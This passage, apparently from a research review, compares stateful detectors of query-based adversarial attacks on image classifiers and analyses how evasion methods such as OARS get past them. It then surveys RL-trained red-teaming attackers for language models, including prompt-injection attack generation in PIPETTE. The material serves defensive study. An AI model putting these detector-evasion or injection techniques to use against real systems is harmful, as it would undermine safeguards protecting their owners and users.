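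Park and colleagues report a low false positive rate and tests against two adaptive attacks. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) count GWAD among the defences claimed to reduce OARS's success rate to 0%.

Filling the histogram takes 258 queries, and a fast attack may be over by then. The angles also depend on the order of the queries, so the pattern breaks up if other users' images arrive in between. An owner could keep a separate histogram for each account, but an attacker with many accounts could then spread the queries among them. The detector that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019 had the same weakness.

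### Training an encoder to see past the changes

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still compares each query with its nearest match, but uses a measure trained for the purpose. It starts with the image encoder of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It leaves the encoder unchanged and trains 20 extra vectors, called prompt tokens, that the encoder processes along with every image.

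For each ImageNet picture x, they make two altered copies, a and b, for instance by cropping. Training lowers

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E(a),E(b))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(E(a),E(k))/\tau\big)}$$

E is the encoder with its tokens, k runs over the images in the batch, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small when a is much more similar to b than to copies of other pictures. If τ is 0.1 and the batch has only one other image, similarities of 0.9 to b and 0.3 to the other image give a loss of 0.002. If both similarities are 0.6, the loss is 0.69. Wang and colleagues then run PGD on both copies, with changes of up to 8/255, and add the same loss for the attacked pair. This trains the encoder to produce similar outputs for versions of one picture even when someone has altered them to make the outputs differ.

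AdvQDet stores a 512-number vector for every query from every user. If a new query's cosine similarity to any stored vector is above 0.9, or 0.95 for small images, AdvQDet returns the answer it gave to the earlier query. This hides a refusal better than a random label would, because someone who sends the same photograph twice gets the same answer twice. However, if the model returns scores, identical scores for two slightly different images strongly suggest that the second answer was a copy.

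In the 2024 tests on five datasets, AdvQDet detected seven ordinary attacks after 2.7 queries on average, and none of them succeeded. Six attacks adapted with OARS also never succeeded on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Spacing queries further apart does little to help an attacker if the encoder still places the noisy images close together.

Wang and colleagues also designed attacks on their own defence. In the harder version, the attacker has the trained encoder and alternates one step of an ordinary black-box attack with ten PGD steps against the encoder. This is close to the repulsion objective, but it uses the attacker's own past queries instead of caught examples. AdvQDet still found a match within the first five queries, and the attacks took roughly 100 times as many queries to converge. But the evaluation counted a single match as a successful detection, so it gives little evidence about an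 attacker who continues after being caught.

Wang and colleagues don't give a measured false positive rate, which is a serious omission for a defence that reuses answers. If it wrongly matched a cat to a lorry, a harmless user would get the wrong label. With 100 million stored queries, the number in the paper's storage estimate, one false match per billion pairs of unrelated images would give each new image about a 10% chance of a false match. Wang and colleagues argue that natural images are spread out enough for a strong encoder to avoid the trade-off between detection and false alarms that Hooda and colleagues described, but this needs to be tested by measuring the false positive rate.

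### Following the model's scores

A harmless security camera also sends many nearly identical images. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang try to separate such traffic from attacks by looking at the model's scores as well as the images. Each step of an attack depends on earlier scores, so the scores tend to drift as the attack proceeds. They expect no such trend in the scores for harmless images.

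Their defence first groups similar queries. It adds a secret offset to the pixel values, rounds them coarsely with some randomness, and compares randomly chosen runs of pixels with those from earlier queries. The randomness is meant to counter a weakness of fast similarity measures. They only approximate the intended measure, so two images can be nearly the same by the intended measure but very different by the approximation. Lee and colleagues used this gap to get past Blacklight without the many trial queries that OARS needs.

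Once a group has 15 queries, the defence takes the class predicted for the first image and lists the probability that the model gave that class for each image in turn. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a sequence are correlated with earlier ones:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}$$

Here n is the number of queries and ρ̂ₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart. If the test compares only neighbouring scores (h = 1), a correlation of 0.6 among 15 queries gives Q = 6.56. Uncorrelated scores would produce a value at least that high about 1% of the time. The defence flags the group if this probability is below 2.5%.

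Lee and colleagues tested the defence on attack queries mixed with ordinary photographs and camera stills. It caught practically all the attack queries, after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. It flagged no harmless queries on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, while Blacklight at its default settings flagged 31% and 42% respectively. A retuned Blacklight raised no false alarms but caught only 67% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet.

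The test against OARS covered only the grouping stage, with two attacks and 20 images from each dataset. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the same two attacks succeeded 35% (HSJA) and 55% (Boundary) of the time. With only 20 images, a defence that let through 14% of attacks would still stop all of them about one time in twenty.

The score test can only clear groups that the grouping stage has flagged, so the complete defence could miss attacks that the grouping stage alone would catch. The OARS result therefore can't replace a test of the whole system. An attacker could also try to keep the scores from drifting in order, which Lee and colleagues don't test.

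They argue that OARS could get past the defence only with so much noise that the attack would be pointless. For HSJA on ImageNet, OARS settled on noise of up to about 18 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 8 against Blacklight, and was still detected. They write in their discussion that OARS does succeed with heavy noise, but their results list no successes. Both could be true if they counted badly distorted images as failures. But the limit on change applies only to the finished example, so noisy queries along the way make an attack less efficient without necessarily making its result unusable.

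A malware classifier often describes a file by a long list of features that are present or absent, and attackers alter files mainly by adding features. Distance measures that work for photographs may not detect this kind of search. Rashid and Such (2023) therefore combine several indicators of an attack in progress in *MalProtect*, and report that this cut the success of query attacks on Android and Windows malware classifiers by more than 80%. Their result supports using several signals rather than similarity alone, but the owner of an image classifier would still have to work out which ones to use.

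### Storage, speed and false alarms

| Defence | Queries before detection | Success of attacks with OARS | Harmless queries flagged | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA, 2024 | About 20 | 4.08% on average, 20% at worst | 0.04%, or 0.23% on video frames | Hashes and at most one new link per query, cleared daily |
| AdvQDet, 2024 | About 3 | 0% | Not measured | 95 GB for 100 million queries |
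| GWAD, 2025 | 258 to fill the histogram | 0%, according to Ali and colleagues | Described as low | The last 256 angles |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | About 20 to 45 | 0% in a small test of the grouping stage | 0% on CIFAR-10, 6% on ImageNet | About 25 MB in tests |

QPA improves most clearly on the older defences by raising fewer false alarms on pictures that are naturally alike. On frames from YouTube videos of faces, Blacklight flagged 31.7% of harmless queries, PIHA 23.7% and QPA 0.23%. This fits Lee and colleagues' results with camera stills. Blacklight raised few false alarms in earlier tests because those tests used mostly unrelated images. Even so, a rate of 6% would mean a lot of false alarms for a busy service.

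None of these defences seems too slow to use. QPA took 1.9 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 and 14.5 on ImageNet, and the June 2026 defence took about 2 and 5, although the two teams used different machines. QPA was at least three times faster than Blacklight on every dataset. Li and colleagues attribute this to QPA keeping only the 20 most suspicious groups in memory and moving the rest to disk. But Blacklight's designers report that its average look-up time doesn't grow with the number of stored queries, so some of the difference may come from the hashing or the software.

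AdvQDet's search time and memory use depend more on how many vectors it stores. Comparing one query with a million stored vectors took 2.6 milliseconds on a graphics card. A plain search through 100 million would take about a quarter of a second, and the vectors wouldn't fit in that card's memory. Wang and colleagues point to approximate search methods that are much faster, but don't measure how many matches AdvQDet would miss with them.

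Limited storage also helps patient attackers, because QPA clears its records every 24 hours. Li and colleagues estimate that an attacker who stopped at the point of detection each day and resumed after the reset would need 333 days to make one adversarial example. They divide the average length of all their attacks, 6,721 queries, by the 20 queries QPA needs to detect one. But a sensible attacker would choose a fast attack. SurFree needed 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and QPA took 45 to detect it, so the same calculation gives about four days.

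### Why surviving OARS isn't enough

OARS fails if a defence doesn't rely on a minimum distance between queries, or sets that distance too large for the attacker to use. An attacker who knows how the new defence works would try to break up QPA's groups, hide the angles that GWAD measures or confuse AdvQDet's encoder instead of searching for that distance. Attacks aimed at a detector's own rules have beaten many earlier detectors.

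OARS also varies a great deal in strength from one group's tests to another's. These are its success rates against the same defence, Blacklight:

| Attack with OARS | Li and colleagues (QPA), 2024 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Lee and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA on CIFAR-10 | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Boundary on CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| HSJA on ImageNet | 50% | 93% | 35% |
| Boundary on ImageNet | 38% | 37% | 55% |

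The figures in the QPA column match those from Feng and colleagues' own tests of OARS. The groups used different settings and query limits, so the rates needn't agree across columns. But Lee and colleagues' 0% for their own defence on CIFAR-10 is very weak evidence, because in their tests the attack never beat Blacklight on that dataset either, while others beat it at least 82% of the time. Their ImageNet result is better evidence, since OARS did beat Blacklight there.

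AdvQDet and GWAD were tested against attackers who knew about the defence. QPA was tested against OARS, query blinding and mixtures of several attacks, but not against an attack aimed at its graph. Li and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that attacks would fail if they took larger steps to break the graph's links, but they don't test this on QPA.

Ali and colleagues ran an independent test in 2026, using an attack they designed to disguise its practice queries much more heavily than OARS does and remove the disguise from the finished example. They also let the attack start again after a defence had cleared its records. Against AdvQDet on ImageNet, they report a success rate of 75.5% at a limit of 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 1, with 22 restarts. At 0.05, the limit in AdvQDet's own tests, the rate was 39%, whereas AdvQDet had stopped every OARS attack at that limit.

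These figures count an image as beaten if the attack succeeds on any run, so restarts raise them. If each run had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 2% per run would be enough to reach 39% over 22 runs. AdvQDet would then still stop nearly every attempt, but an attacker could get past it by retrying.

QPA and GWAD did worse, and their weaknesses were more basic. Ali and colleagues found both vulnerable to attacks with an L∞ limit, whereas QPA's designers had tested it mostly against L2 versions. They describe GWAD as significantly vulnerable even to the unmodified Square attack, although they gave GWAD a full histogram from the start. Square wasn't among the six attacks in GWAD's main tests, and because it doesn't estimate a gradient from noise, it is less likely to produce the angles that GWAD was trained to recognise.

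Results for one defence can go out of date quickly. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) describe an attack that needs only the predicted label. It uses the frequencies in an image to choose a good starting direction, then refines that direction with few queries. They report that Blacklight detected none of it. They don't claim the same for QPA, AdvQDet, GWAD or the June 2026 defence, and Blacklight's failure is little evidence about those because they measure different things. A short attack would be a useful test for QPA and GWAD in particular, because both need time to gather evidence.

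Ali and colleagues also tried combining stateful defences with random changes to the input, such as cropping and resizing each image before classifying it. This cut attack success by up to 26.5%. The attacker has to avoid detection while learning from noisier answers, and averaging out the noise takes more queries, which gives the detector more queries to examine.

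## Can defenders use repulsion to find the gaps first?

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before others do. For a language model, this usually means looking for prompts that make it give a harmful answer or follow instructions it should ignore. People can write these prompts by hand, but developers also train a second language model to write them in bulk. That model tends to find one trick that works and repeat it, but a repulsion term can push it to look for others.

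### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Developers usually train the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a reward. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge, often another language model, decides whether the attack worked. A common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several attacks that have the same goal. If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, attack i gets the score

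$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. The average is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. Training then makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely. A near-copy of an old success scores as much as an attack of a new kind, and the model already knows how to write the copy.

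Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how attack variety changed in three runs that rewarded only success. After every two attacker updates, the target learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. Tava defined variety as the average distance between the embeddings of eight attacks with the same goal. An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes for a whole text. After 24 attacker updates, variety had fallen to 61–63% of its starting level. Over the same period, the share of goals for which the attacker's first attempt fooled the original target rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

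In two runs variety rose before it declined, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level, so a short test would have shown an increase. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, variety ended at 0.68 to 0.72 times its starting level. Tava decided to stop the runs after seeing intermediate results, so the statistical margins are probably too narrow. But the mix of strategies also changed. An automatic labelling tool sorted the successful attacks into seven strategy families, and a single family held 63% of the 5,616 latest successes but none of the untrained attacker's 20.

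A follow-up by Tava (2026), *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that the changing target did not cause the loss of variety in attacks. After 12 updates, variety had fallen to 0.50 of its starting level against a fixed target, but only to 0.89 against one that kept learning. Retraining the target turns some old successes into failures, which encourages the attacker to try something else. This delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Attacks closest to earlier successes still worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those closest to earlier failures, so the attacker was still rewarded for staying close to what had worked. Each setting had only one run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

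### Repelling from successes instead of detections

A variety reward gives the attacker a higher score for attacks that differ from earlier ones. It has the same form as the repulsion objective used to evade detectors, but the earlier attacks are usually ones that succeeded, not ones that a detector caught.

An intruder can keep reusing a prompt that works, but the owner intends to close each gap. An example of a different gap may therefore be valuable to the owner even if it works less often.

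In 2024, Hong and colleagues introduced curiosity-driven red teaming, which added a reward for novelty, measured by wording and by embeddings, to push the attacker towards prompts it hadn't tried. Later that year, Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks for differing from past attempts in *Diverse and effective red teaming with auto-generated rewards and multi-step reinforcement learning*.

### How to tell whether two attacks are alike

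The simplest measure is word overlap, which counts the short runs of words a text shares with a set of reference texts. A common version is the BLEU score, which is called Self-BLEU when the references are the model's own other outputs. "The cat lay on the mat" shares five of its six words, and three of its five word pairs, with "The cat sat on the mat". "A kitten rested upon a rug" shares none, although it means nearly the same.

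Embeddings catch that kind of paraphrase because texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, which the attacker's owner can compare by cosine similarity. But embeddings also reflect topic, so an advertisement for shoes and one for insurance may have quite different vectors even if both rely on the same false deadline.

A strategy-based measure is meant to compare the tricks that texts use, regardless of topic, so it would count the two advertisements as alike. But someone has to define the strategies or find them automatically, and a model usually has to decide which ones a text uses, so that model's mistakes affect the reward. As with feature vectors, an attack can change a lot by one measure and hardly at all by another.

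### The penalty in TriPlay-RL

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, train three language models in turn: an attacker, a target that learns to resist it, and a judge. The attacker starts with 200 harmful requests and rewrites them using nine techniques. Its reward is

$$R=\sum_i w_iR_i+R_{\text{sem}}-P_{\text{div}}$$

The sum rewards success against several target models, weighted by w. R_sem is a bonus for keeping the aim of the original request, without which the attacker could drift towards prompts that are easy but pointless. P_div is the repulsion term. Every successful attack goes into a pool, and the method compares each new success with the pool by Self-BLEU and by average embedding similarity. It turns each similarity x into a penalty

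$$y(x)=e^{kx}-1,\qquad k=\ln\frac{11}{6}$$

and P_div is a weighted sum of the two penalties. Because e^k is 11/6, a similarity of 0.5 costs √(11/6) − 1, or 0.354, and a similarity of 1 costs 11/6 − 1, or 0.833. A straight line between the same endpoints would charge 0.417 at the halfway point.

Tan and colleagues chose a curve so that the penalty would grow faster as prompts became more alike. Going from a similarity of 0 to 0.1 adds 0.063 to the penalty, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.108. Two rewrites of the same harmful request will always resemble each other somewhat, and the curve penalizes that resemblance lightly while penalizing near-copies more. But the curve is never more than about 0.063 below the straight line, so the weight on the whole penalty probably matters more than its shape.

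The paper prints both similarity scores with a minus sign, which can't be right. With that sign, an exact copy would have x = −1, and the "penalty" would add 0.455 to the reward. The paper also defines its variety score as 1 minus the average similarity and reports only values between 0 and 1, which fits only if similarity is positive.

Because the embedding similarity is averaged over the pool, a new attack can copy a stored one with little penalty. If it is identical to one of 100 stored attacks and has a similarity of 0 to the rest, its average similarity is 0.01 and the penalty is only 0.006. Self-BLEU should catch an exact copy, because BLEU counts a phrase as matched if any of the references contains it, but a paraphrase of a single stored attack could escape both measures. Penalising the highest similarity instead of the average, as the general repulsion objective does, would fix this.

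### What variety costs, and what it buys

Tan and colleagues trained attackers with and without the penalty, and with and without a target that learned alongside them. They measured success against two models, one much easier to attack than the other.

| How the attacker trained | Variety score | Success against the easier model | Success against the harder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning target, penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
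| Learning target, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Fixed target, penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Fixed target, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker with neither safeguard wrote almost the same prompt every time, which worked nearly always on the easier model and hardly ever on the harder one. The paper's text gives the rate on the harder model as 2.8%, probably copied from the row above. The learning target increased variety far more than the penalty did, which agrees with Tava's comparison of fixed and changing targets.

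Once the target was learning, the penalty lowered the attacker's success rate by 5.5 percentage points against the easier model and raised it by 0.6 against the harder one. If each rate comes from 1,000 attacks, the number used for the variety score, the 0.6-point difference could easily be chance. So the table is good evidence that a very repetitive attacker generalises badly, but only weak evidence that the penalty helps much when the target is already learning.

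*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested generalisation more directly. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at NVIDIA, receives a goal in ordinary words, which may not have appeared in its training. A language model with a checklist judged whether attacks succeeded during training, and separate programs judged attacks on the unseen goals. Training without any reward for variety raised average success from 34% to 85% on the training goals and from 21% to 29% on the unseen ones. It also made the attacks slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

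The researchers then added a term that rewarded low average embedding similarity to a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model. This set was not made up of known successes or detected attacks. In one setting, the term slightly reduced success on the training goals, but it raised success on the unseen goals and made the successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's.

In another setting, which had given the best results without the variety term, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the goals it had trained on. Padmakumar and colleagues couldn't explain this, and they ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how often it would happen. One possible cause is that the term rewarded unusual attacks whether or not they worked. The appendix lists the reward for success as 0.2, with equal weight on the variety term. At those values, lowering the similarity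 by 0.3 would increase the reward more than succeeding would. But the appendix lists the same values for the run that went well, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think more tuning might prevent the collapse.

A fixed reference set also lets the attacker move to one new kind of attack and repeat it indefinitely, because the set never grows to include it.

### Making the strategy vary, not just the wording

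The attacker can also collect a variety reward by rephrasing. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines two earlier red-teaming methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. RL-Hammer's designers tried rewarding low word overlap and distance between embeddings. They found that their attacker earned these rewards by changing capital letters and wording or adding irrelevant text, while its strategy stayed the same. PISmith encourages randomness in word choice, which doesn't measure strategy either.

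One solution is to decide in advance what should vary. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) make a grid of 14 kinds of harm against a list of attack styles. They train several specialised attackers, rewarding them both for succeeding and for producing attacks that fit a requested cell. Training examples come from a store of attacks organised by the same grid. The store uses a method called MAP-Elites, which compares a new attack only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre attack can be kept in an empty cell while a stronger one is rejected from an occupied cell.

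This kind of search uses the QD-score, the sum of the quality of the best attack in each cell. An attacker that scores 0.95 in five cells and nothing elsewhere gets 4.75, while one that scores 0.6 in 20 cells gets 12. Wang and colleagues report improvements of 26% in QD-score and 28% in grid coverage over earlier methods. Their target models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-5-Chat.

Attackers gain nothing by rewording an attack, because the paraphrase lands in the same cell of the grid. Gaps are also easy to see, since an empty cell is either a combination that the target resists or one that the attackers haven't managed to exploit. But the grid has no cell for a strategy that its designers didn't list.

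PIPETTE builds its list from the attacks themselves:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task.
2. A second model turns each description into an embedding.
3. A method called dictionary learning looks for a smaller set of basic strategies that can be mixed to reproduce the descriptions.
4. For each new attack, the system finds the mix of known strategies that matches it best. A language model then rates, from 1 to 5, how fully those strategies explain the attack.

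Step 3 minimises

$$\tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_1$$

X contains the embedded descriptions, D contains the basic strategies, and Γ gives the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term is the error in reproducing the descriptions. The second, weighted by α, penalises using many strategies, so each description combines only a few.

Rescaling the rating from step 4 to run from 0 to 1 gives the explainability score ES. The attacker's extra reward is

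$$r=s\,(1-ES)$$

where s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. A successful attack with a rating of 5 earns nothing extra, because known strategies explain it completely. With a rating of 2, ES is 0.25 and the attack earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing however unusual it is, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense.

PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary at intervals, so a new strategy soon stops being rewarded. It also keeps the old strategies in the dictionary, because otherwise the attacker could return to one that had been dropped. Similarly, a retrained detector can lose its ability to catch old attacks.

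To test coverage, He and colleagues built a dictionary from each method's successes and measured how well it explained attacks from a separate collection. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for one target model and 0.35 for another, while PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77, but PIPETTE had trained on this kind of score, and nobody has checked the rating model against human judgments. A better test is to train an agent on the attacks and see whether it resists new ones.

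### Do the varied attacks make better training data?

Tan and colleagues' target became more robust over ten rounds. The success rate of attacks on their 14-billion-parameter model fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one public benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another, while its reasoning scores hardly changed. But they compared only the attackers with and without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the target's improvement came from variety in the attacks.

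He and colleagues compared RL-Hammer, PISmith and PIPETTE as sources of training data. Each method attacked the same 560 training tasks, and the researchers used the successful attacks to train agents. They then tested the agents on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that weren't in the training data. Two of these attacks were adaptive searches that could make about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. In supervised training the agent learns to copy safe actions, and in reinforcement learning it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injected instructions.

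| Agent and training | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | PIPETTE data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on 69% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer's on only 33%, yet training on PISmith's data produced the less robust agent in three of the four comparisons. An attacker's success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how useful its attacks will be for training. Training on PIPETTE's data produced the most robust agent in every comparison.

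With 40 tasks, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith ranges from one task to eight. PIPETTE's best result is one successful attack in 40, with a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 13%. The consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than any single figure.

PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B compared with 7,132 for PISmith and 4,282 for RL-Hammer, and the methods sampled them differently. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the results, since PISmith's larger collection usually did worse than RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues still say they haven't established that poor coverage of strategies is the only cause.

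Refusing most tasks, which can make an agent look robust, doesn't seem to explain these results. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training. After supervised training, it completed 30% with PIPETTE's data, but only 15% with RL-Hammer's and 16% with PISmith's. Training on PIPETTE's varied attacks therefore reduced its usefulness less, though losing a quarter of its completed tasks would still be a serious drawback.

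The full PIPETTE system avoids that loss by also changing how the agent trains. It must check what it reads for instructions before acting, and it gets feedback on individual words as well as on the final outcome. With these changes, Llama-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks. The two adaptive searches succeeded 0% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% and 12.5% against an older trained defence on the same model. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the rates were 2.5% and 5%, compared with 15% and 30% against another trained defence.

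On prewritten attacks, those older defences did almost as well as PIPETTE, with average attack success rates all below 1%. PIPETTE had a clear lead only when the attacker could keep searching. But the full system changed both the attacks and the training method, so that lead can't be credited to variety alone. The searches also used a small 4-billion-parameter model to write attacks, and a stronger model or a larger budget might find more gaps.

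PIPETTE searches for weaknesses only in the original agent, then trains it once. Training may create new weaknesses, which that search couldn't have found. Running the attacker again on the hardened agent could find them, but He and colleagues expect that the attacker might succeed too rarely to learn anything. A variety reward given only for successful attacks wouldn't help the attacker until it found one.
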